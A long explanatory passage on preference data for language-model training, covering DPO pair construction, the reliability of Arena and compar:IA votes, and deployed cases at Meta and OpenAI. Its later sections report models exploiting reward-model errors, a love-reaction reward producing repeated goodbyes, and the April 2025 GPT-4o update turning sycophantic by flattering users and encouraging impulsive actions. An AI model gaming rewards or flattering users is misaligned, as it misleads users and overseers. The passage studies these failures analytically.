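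The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, another open model, used no judge for the pairs that Lambert describes. Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, wrote each chosen response, and a model with 0.6 billion wrote each rejected one. The labels depend entirely on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. The argument for this approach, known as delta learning, is that the difference between the responses matters more than which models wrote them. Some labels must be wrong, since a small model sometimes gives the better answer, but the contrast is usually clear.

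Neither kind of "preference" records what any particular person wanted. A judge model also has biases. GPT-4, for example, tends to favor long answers and answers that resemble its own. If GPT-4 chooses the training pairs, DPO can pass these biases on to the new model.

The developers of LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models, published a complete example of how to build such a dataset. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, trained one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 32 billion, using SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the SFT model wrote four responses. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The response with the highest score became the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one, but only if the highest score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points.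 Four sets of scores show how this works:

| Scores of the four responses | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 5 | One pair: 9 chosen, 5 rejected |
| 9, 8, 5, 5 | Up to two pairs, each with the 9 as the chosen response |
| 8, 8, 7, 7 | No pair, because the gap is too small |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | No pair, because even the best response is too weak |

In the last row, a plain comparison would have labeled the 6 as "chosen". Responses to safety prompts were scored on a separate scale from 1 to 5, where the gap had to be at least 1 point and the highest score had to be above 3.

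Liu and colleagues also discarded pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep DPO from simply teaching the model to write more. They told the judge not to mark responses down for the length of the reasoning before the answer. They built a separate dataset for each of the two models from that model's own responses, with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

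They set β to 0.5, five times Meta's value. If people preferred one response to another 80% of the time, the best policy under DPO would multiply the preferred response's odds by 4² = 16 at this setting, compared with about a million at β = 0.1. The learning rate was 9 × 10⁻⁷, about a tenth of Meta's. With 256 pairs per update, two passes through the smaller model's data took only about 1,200 updates.

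Liu and colleagues chose their judge partly on legal grounds. They ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama for producing training data, because those models' terms restrict how others may use the output or release models trained on it. A developer who wants to publish both a model and its data therefore may not be able to use the strongest judge available.

The larger model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation test, against 7.33 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the judge. It answered 52% of difficult science questions in English correctly, against 67% for gpt-oss-20b. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations, so people took no part in either the DPO comparisons or this test. The published results don't include the SFT models that the finished models came from, so they don't show how much DPO contributed.

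### Training recipes in 2026

LLM-jp-4 is unusual among recent models in relying on DPO for its whole final stage. Lambert and Timbers wrote in a June 2026 survey that training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the center of training. By 2026, several developers were training separate models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then combining them into one.

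The most prominent way of combining them is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A general model, the student, writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the specialist, or teacher, for that subject. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This method keeps the KL penalty from RLHF but replaces the reference model with a teacher and removes the reward. The student gets information about every token, while a comparison gives at most one bit about two whole responses. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to ten or more teachers.

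The survey's outlines of these three models include no DPO stage, and neither do those of Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. NVIDIA had used DPO for Nemotron 4 two years earlier. But the outlines are short, and the developers may still have used DPO or human comparisons. MiMo's developers trained specialist models with older methods before combining them, and GLM-5's training ends with a stage of "general" reinforcement learning, for which a reward model trained on comparisons would be an obvious source of rewards.

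## How reliable and representative users' choices are

Paid annotators or AI models made nearly all the comparisons used to train Llama 3 and the open models that followed it. Users could supply many more, about questions that matter to them, but nobody trains them or checks their work. Chatbot companies keep their products' records private, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how well users choose. Researchers rely mainly on public comparison sites, logs of ordinary conversations and simulations.

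### What companies disclose about choices in their products

Google tells users of AI Studio that it may occasionally show them two responses to a prompt and ask which they prefer. Voting is voluntary, and Google asks people not to give feedback on conversations that contain confidential or personal information. It uses the feedback to "provide, improve, and develop" its products and machine learning technologies, which could mean training a model on the votes or only using them to decide which of two models to release.

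The messages ChatGPT has shown users are open to the same two readings. One, which a user quotes in *Stupid Feature*, was "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Another, quoted in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, described users as "giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", which sounds more like a test of a model that already exists.

ChatGPT users can opt out of having OpenAI train on their conversations. But if they then give feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The page doesn't mention choices between two responses, so users who have opted out can't tell from it whether choosing one has the same effect. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, or on business customers' conversations unless the customer opts in.

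For the first version of ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between the chatbot and people it calls AI trainers, picked some of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them. The reward model learned from those rankings, not from users' choices. In a more recent overview, OpenAI lists both users and human trainers as sources of information but doesn't mention comparisons.

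Other chatbots' help pages cover only ratings of single responses. When a user presses a thumbs button in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons in the Gemini app also send the conversation to Google. Trained reviewers may read it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, according to its *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

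On these pages, none of the three companies says how often users see two responses, how many users pick one, or what share of the choices ends up in training data. The companies also do not describe any check for careless choices.

### Public records: Arena and compar:IA

Arena, the site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, has released several sets of votes. The set from April to July 2025 has 135,634 votes on 53 models, with the text of the prompts and responses. An older log has about 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. It lacks the text but identifies each voter by a scrambled code based on their network address, so researchers can follow the same voter over time, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

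The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, to gather data in French. The paper *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Visitors tick a box to consent to reuse of their data, type a prompt and read two anonymous responses. They can vote on the whole conversation or react to single messages. The site then names the models and estimates how much energy they used. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the data is in French.

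The data come under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open license, but their use in RLHF and DPO is limited because nobody may train on responses from proprietary models or from some of the open ones. Of the 104 models on the site, 29 are proprietary. If the site paired all models equally often, about 52% of pairs would contain no proprietary response, and the restrictions on open models would reduce the usable share further.

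An AI model screens every conversation for personal data before publication. If it finds any, the site's staff leave out the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. The site has no accounts and keeps only short-term session codes, so a researcher can't track one person's votes over several months.

Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily. Science, technology and education account for 32% of its prompts, and Termignon and colleagues expected a national digital-skills program to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Some votes probably come from class exercises, where students don't personally need the answer.

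### Detecting careless users

In a forum complaint titled *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, one ChatGPT user wrote that when short of time they skip both responses or pick one at random. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. A company can't simply check such choices against known correct answers, because users write their own prompts and see each pair only once.

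Cai and Li propose a way to estimate carelessness from the choices alone. The company draws the two responses from models of unequal quality. Let *p* be the probability that people in general prefer the better model's response, and let η (eta) be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The probability that this user picks the better model's response is then

$$P(\text{picks the better model's response})=\tfrac12+\eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

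A user with η = 0 is tossing a coin, and one with η = 1 chooses as the population would. For three pairs of models, the formula gives:

| Attentiveness | Equal models (*p* = 0.5) | Moderate gap (*p* = 0.7) | Large gap (*p* = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 98% |

The first column shows why ordinary comparisons, in which both responses come from the same model, can't identify careless users. Careful and careless users both pick each side half the time. When the responses come from models of unequal quality, careless users gradually stand out because they choose the weaker model's response too often.

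Suppose half of all users are attentive and pick the better model with probability *p* = 0.7, while the other half choose at random. If a user picked the better model in 35 of 50 choices, the odds are about 61 to 1 that they are attentive. If they picked it 25 times, the odds are about 78 to 1 that they are choosing at random. At 30 times, the evidence is nearly even. A short record is much less useful, because three such picks out of four give odds of only 1.6 to 1 that the user is attentive. In Arena's older log, the average voter code has fewer than four votes.

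In practice, a company doesn't know how attentiveness varies across its users. Cai and Li's algorithm starts with a guess, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats. It drops the least attentive users' choices before DPO.

Cai and Li tested the effect of removing less attentive users in a simulation of 400 users who made 50 choices each. A reward model determined which response an attentive user would pick. In one test, 80% of the users had an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on all the choices beat the version from before this training 63% of the time. Training only on choices from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised this win rate to 67%. With prompts from another dataset, the same filtering raised it from 67% to 73%, but by only one percentage point when attentiveness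 varied more smoothly across users.

They also varied the gap between the two models that wrote the responses. The last column shows what filtering would achieve if the company knew everyone's true attentiveness:

| Probability that the better model's response wins | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
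| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering out careless users had no effect when the two models were equally good, as the formula predicts. Careless users are easiest to spot when one model is much better than the other, but the weaker model's responses may then be so poor that a model trained with DPO learns little from the contrast.

The method's main weakness is that an unusual taste can look like carelessness. Suppose the weaker model writes shorter answers, and a user who reads everything closely likes short answers enough to pick that model half the time. The formula gives this user an attentiveness of zero. Cai and Li point out the same problem more generally. Someone who picks the better model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with a *p* of 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with a *p* of 1, and the choices would be identical either way.

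In their experiments, Cai and Li assume the average *p* is known and the same for every user. They suggest grouping similar users when it isn't. Without this correction, the filter removes people with minority preferences along with careless ones, so the remaining data overstate how much users agree. The simulation couldn't reveal this harm because all its attentive users followed one reward model.

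### What votes reward and how much tastes differ

How often the filter would make this mistake depends on how much attentive users disagree. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated this from about 115,000 votes on English-language prompts in two Arena releases. An AI model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues then fitted a model in which users give different weights to accuracy, length, formatting and other features. For a voter with average tastes and an average prompt, excluding "both bad" votes, the estimates imply:

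| Difference between two otherwise identical responses | Share who pick the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| With a table against without | 54% |
| With emoji against without | about 52% |
| On the right of the screen against the left | about 50.5% |

Voters tend to vote against clearly wrong answers, but a one-standard-deviation increase in length wins more votes than raising the accuracy score from 7 to 10. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, that increase makes a response roughly three times as long. Some of the extra text may be useful detail that the accuracy score doesn't measure. The accuracy scores are also uncertain, since a second AI judge gave the same rating of low, medium or high for only 81% of responses.

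The right-hand response wins only slightly more often, which suggests that Arena users as a group have no strong habit of picking one side. Some users could still favor the left and others the right, cancelling each other out, and this figure can't be used to detect people who pick at random.

Arena can correct its leaderboard for length and formatting, using a method called style control. It adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

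$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\big(r_a-r_b+\gamma\,(s_a-s_b)\big)$$

Here *s* measures features such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and γ is their estimated effect on votes. If a model wins 60% of the time against an equally good rival only because it writes more, the style term accounts for the whole advantage and the two models get the same score *r*. However, the correction does not distinguish padding from useful explanation. It also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still teaches the model to write more.

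Users' preferences vary widely, which averages hide. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer responses without tables, although tables win slightly more votes overall. They also estimate that 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter responses. When they applied the estimated preferences to ten models, 53% of simulated users had a different best model from the average user. Because preferences vary this much, Cai and Li's filter could easily misclassify a discerning user as careless.

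Fradkin and colleagues inferred the variety of tastes from the overall pattern of votes and didn't follow individual voters, so some apparent disagreement between people may be one person wanting different things on different days.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to summarize users' preferences from their past messages in WildChat, a public dataset of over a million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of 5,000 users, 36% seemed to prefer concise responses and 50% expansive ones. The 36% is four times the estimate from Arena, though the methods are too different for a direct comparison. Still, it is plausible that an Arena visitor judging two models rewards thoroughness more than someone who has to read and use the answer.

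A developer who records who made each choice can also use the differences between users' tastes instead of averaging them. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks among ten models' responses. It beat a fixed model 54% of the time when it used only the prompt and the average user's tastes, and 65% of the time when it used full information about each user's tastes. After 40 choices by a user, the service closed 58% of the gap in average benefit between these two versions. No real users judged these picks, so the figures depend on the estimated tastes being right.

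### Who casts the votes

Voting on Arena is voluntary, and Fradkin and colleagues warn that people may be more likely to vote when a response suits their tastes. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of the votes they studied came from the most active 1% of voter codes. A developer who gives every vote equal weight in training therefore gives the most active voters much more influence over the model than a typical visitor has.

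Feedback buttons also produce an unrepresentative sample of users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and add that those who do often have strong opinions. Having more users would make the sample larger but not more representative, unless those who don't usually give feedback also started to respond.

A small number of votes can decide which model leads Arena. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, then recomputed the scores without them. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

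Huang and colleagues picked the most influential votes, so their result is a worst case. It shows that the leading models were nearly tied, not that voters choose badly. A reward model learns from patterns across many responses, so three odd votes would affect it much less than they affect a close contest for first place.

### Rising standards

Users' standards can also change while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that their developers had not altered. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

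The choice between the two responses was much steadier. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Voters' standards can rise without changing which answer they prefer. Suppose a voter considers two answers worth 6 and 5, and accepts anything worth at least 4. The voter picks the first. If the minimum rises to 7, the same voter says both are bad, although the first is still better.

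Chen and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations, such as harder prompts or a change in who visits the site:

| What they held fixed | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| The pair of models | 1.71 points |
| The pair, with adjustments for language, topic and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| The pair and the voter | 1.90 points |
| The pair, using only each voter's first vote | 1.25 points |

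The third row, which covers people who returned over at least a month, shows that the same voters became harsher. The last row shows that newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, so experience on Arena can't be the only cause. People had probably grown used to better chatbots elsewhere. Across the whole site, models improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet about 20% of votes were "both are bad" in both months.

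Comparisons keep their meaning longer than ratings of whether a response is acceptable. A thumbs up from 2023 might have been a thumbs down in 2024, so a developer who pools the two for a method such as KTO mixes different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest regularly including unchanged models as a reference. When they subtracted the monthly shift in other models' votes, the average rise for 18 models was 0.19 points a month instead of 1.40.

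Plain comparisons are affected too. The share of votes with a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, which leaves fewer pairs for DPO. In 2023, when the site had fewer votes and models, the stronger model's share of wins did drop for several months. The log doesn't show whether people demanded more or noticed more mistakes. It ends in August 2024, so it also doesn't show whether standards have kept rising since.

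### Preferences inferred from follow-up messages

Most users never see two responses side by side, but many reveal in their next message that something was wrong with the one they got. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback, such as a correction or clarification | 26.51% |
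| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, users were retrying a request and giving feedback in 83% of their messages. Complaints and corrections are about 20 times as common as praise, so rejected responses are easy to find but chosen ones are scarce.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to build preference pairs from chatbot conversations. GPT-4 identified messages that expressed dissatisfaction, summarized what the user wanted, and wrote a new response to match. If the sourdough user had replied to the vague answer, "I just want to know if it's dead," the vague answer would become the rejected response and GPT-4's direct one the chosen response. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both responses, but was given the summary only when writing the chosen one. The method produced 20,281 pairs from about 149,000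 conversations.

These pairs differ from a user's choice because the user never saw the chosen response. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs with GPT-4 as the judge. Given a checklist of the user's wishes, GPT-4 favored its own new responses in over 70% of cases but those by smaller models in only about half, so the researchers filtered the smaller models' responses. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often favored the response written without knowledge of the user's wishes, so its own standards evidently differed from what the user wanted.

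DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the real response that displeased the user as the rejected one. The model in training writes the chosen response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new chosen responses and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues compared this with iterative DPO, in which the model wrote the rejected responses as well. Both used all the available complaints and started from Qwen 2.5 models:

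| Model and training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval win rate | The same, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 46.2 | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| DRIFT, two rounds | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 51.4 | 32.9% | 37.9% |
| DRIFT, two rounds | 58.3 | 45.3% | 44.9% |

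DRIFT did better than iterative DPO on every measure, but much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Its gains of about 9 points in win rate shrink to 3 points for the smaller model and little more than 1 for the larger when the benchmark corrects for length.

It is also unclear how much the users contributed. The rejected responses came from ChatGPT and the chosen ones from Qwen, so DPO training may have reflected differences between the two models as well as what annoyed people. When Wang and colleagues applied DRIFT to UltraFeedback, where an AI model had judged the responses, the larger model's win rate rose by at most 12.3 points, compared with 12.1 when they used real users' complaints.

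Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise its responses using users' follow-up messages, then trained it with DPO to prefer the revisions. They also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences. In a second method, the model wrote 64 responses to a request, and a reward model given the summary picked the best and the worst as a training pair. The second method reached a length-corrected win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval, the highest of the methods they compared. The first raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that test used simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. Real users may not notice the mistake, or may object to a correct step.

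All these methods run the basic risk of misreading a message. When Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human experts, agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which is the signal used to identify rejected responses. "Make it shorter" may mean that the answer was too long, or that the user liked it and wants a version for a text message. One criterion for dissatisfaction was an unrealistic expectation, where the fault may lie with the request. Borovkov and colleagues found a similar problem among customer-support operators, whose overrides often replaced acceptable suggestions.

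Jin and colleagues introduced another source of error when they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones by Llama, to avoid training on OpenAI's outputs. A user's complaint that ChatGPT had left out the statistics could then be paired with a Llama response that included them. The researchers discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential. It protects against bad revisions, but it also lets the reward model's score override the user's feedback about what they wanted.

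## What happened when deployed chatbots were trained on user approval

A company can test a model trained on people's approval by giving it to some users and an older model to others, then comparing how the two groups behave. Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of such tests on chatbots with millions of users. Meta also tuned a model to win votes on Arena. These cases involve different kinds of feedback:

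| Chatbot | Feedback | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' choices, with users' reactions as a small addition | Mainly comparisons |
| Meta AI | Users' "love" reactions | Reactions to single responses |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Users' thumbs up and thumbs down | Reactions to single responses |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Arena | Visitors' votes | Comparisons |

In these cases, no company reported training on its own users' choices between two responses, although OpenAI used such choices to test the GPT-4o update.

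### Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B and developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, releasing the characters to the public in July 2024. Meta mainly wanted people to chat more, so annotators compared responses by how engaging they were.

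Some annotators judged responses to logged conversations, and others chatted with a character and compared two responses at every turn. Meta dropped pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score responses on those features. It then trained the reward model on the remaining pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Meta also trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, such as whether a user would give a thumbs up or send another message within 10 minutes. Meta used these predictions only as a supplement, because users' reactions were noisy even after heavy filtering, while it could control the quality of its annotators' comparisons.

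Each version went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues call DPO a "small patch" for urgent safety and style problems. For example, the characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English responses higher. Meta added SFT examples and DPO pairs based on these failures, and collected more comparisons to correct the reward model. On a set of difficult test prompts, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

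**From online DPO to GRPO.** For the reinforcement learning stage, Meta first used online DPO and later switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes a group of *G* responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them all. The advantage of each response is its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

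The group's average replaces PPO's value model, and the rest of the update resembles PPO's. If four responses score 4, 3, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Online DPO would typically pair the 4 with the 0 and leave out the other two responses.

Meta trained two models from the same starting point and data, one with each loss, and compared them on live users. Engagement breadth, the average share of the test period in which a user was active, was 1.52% higher with GRPO. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the responses.

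The choice of prompts made more difference than the choice of loss. Training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier versions raised breadth by 1.6% and engagement depth, the average activity per active user, by 10.6%. Reward models became less accurate on newer conversations. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly ordered 72.5% of the pairs in that month's batch of logged conversations, but only 57.5% in December's.

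**Successes and a failure.** Meta tested each new version for seven days against the one in use. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement. Three of the results were:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Before version 12 was released, the reward model scored its response higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users' conversations, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from conversations with Meta's own testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model, as also happens in controlled experiments. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 was a success, so emojis alone don't explain version 12's failure.

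Meta now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. Meta had also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed to the recovery.

**Why Meta kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning.** Nie and colleagues found several biases in the models that predicted users' reactions:

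- Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question, but did give one to the answer that followed. The predictions therefore favored long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs up came at the end of a conversation, where responses are full of thanks and good wishes.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict a reaction from the activity alone.
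- The predictions depended heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The last two biases affect comparisons much less, because both responses belong to the same conversation and anything they share cancels out. Meta used only the predictions for thumbs up and for continuing the conversation, and only to help pick responses for SFT.

Correcting the reward doesn't always remove an unwanted behavior. In one experiment, Meta deleted all emojis from responses before scoring them, so using emojis could not raise the reward. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the prompts. Meta therefore began cleaning the prompts as well.

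Comparisons contain noise too, but it did little harm in training. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs, then trained one reward model on the unanimous choices and another on one randomly picked choice per pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, both models were about 71% accurate, up from 67% before training. When the test used a single annotator's choice for each pair, accuracy for this type of model rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. A company that tests a reward model on single choices could miss a real improvement.

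Training for engagement weakened other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the Llama model. The characters did get better at staying in role, violating their instructions in 5.8% of responses in version 8, down from 26.6% in version 2. The engagement measures don't show whether people were better off for chatting more.

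### "Love" reactions in Meta AI

Another group at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), did use a user reaction as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a response to add a heart. Only about one response in 1,000 gets one of these "love" reactions.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because the users who gave them tended to come back. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

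They trained a model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had received one. To check the model, they took ten versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to attract hearts. They averaged the predictions for each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the changes in the number of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95.

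Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. All three used a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, both trained on annotators' comparisons, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They differed only in the weight of the predicted love reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
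| Hearts per 10,000 responses | 10 | 11 | 12.8 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain from the smaller weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. For the larger weight, the interval is 19% to 37%. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model, so the table doesn't show whether users also found the answers less helpful.

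The "bye" problem arose because people often give a heart when they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, especially when the user's message was unclear. One response with a high predicted chance of a heart answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

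Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Average response length hardly changed, and the gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The prediction model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so this reward did little to favor accuracy.

It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering these cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

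Lowering the weight worked best. At a weight of 0.1, "bye" became more common, but the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes. They also suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is high, but they had not yet tried this.

The prediction model correctly predicted that the new versions would attract more hearts, but the assumption that more hearts meant better responses was weak. A correlation of 0.95 among models that weren't trained for hearts doesn't test that assumption. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

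### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledged can favor agreeable answers. Other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

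Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but their combination could still do harm. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. After any one change, the honest answer is still ahead by 0.3. After all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1, and training makes the model more likely to give it.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side responses, and how much they used ChatGPT. The results suggested that people liked the model, though OpenAI doesn't give separate results for each measure. The usual automated tests also looked good.

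Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results from users and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call". On the night of April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

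The user tests were a weak safeguard because they partly measured approval, which the company had trained the model for. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a reward based on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and its ratings in the test then improve.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over behavior problems even when user tests look good. It gave no figures on how well these measures worked.

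OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback, or whether that feedback alone would have caused it.

### Tuning for Arena votes

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released a different model to the public. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the entry "to optimize for human preference".

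LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, including the responses and votes. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of the models it faced, and often contained emojis. It ranked second on the ordinary leaderboard and fifth when LMArena corrected for style. The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder cautions that the models' scores were often close, so a large difference in rank can exaggerate the difference in votes.

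Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta hasn't explained how it tuned the experimental version, so it isn't clear whether the company trained the model on Arena votes or only adjusted its style to suit voters.

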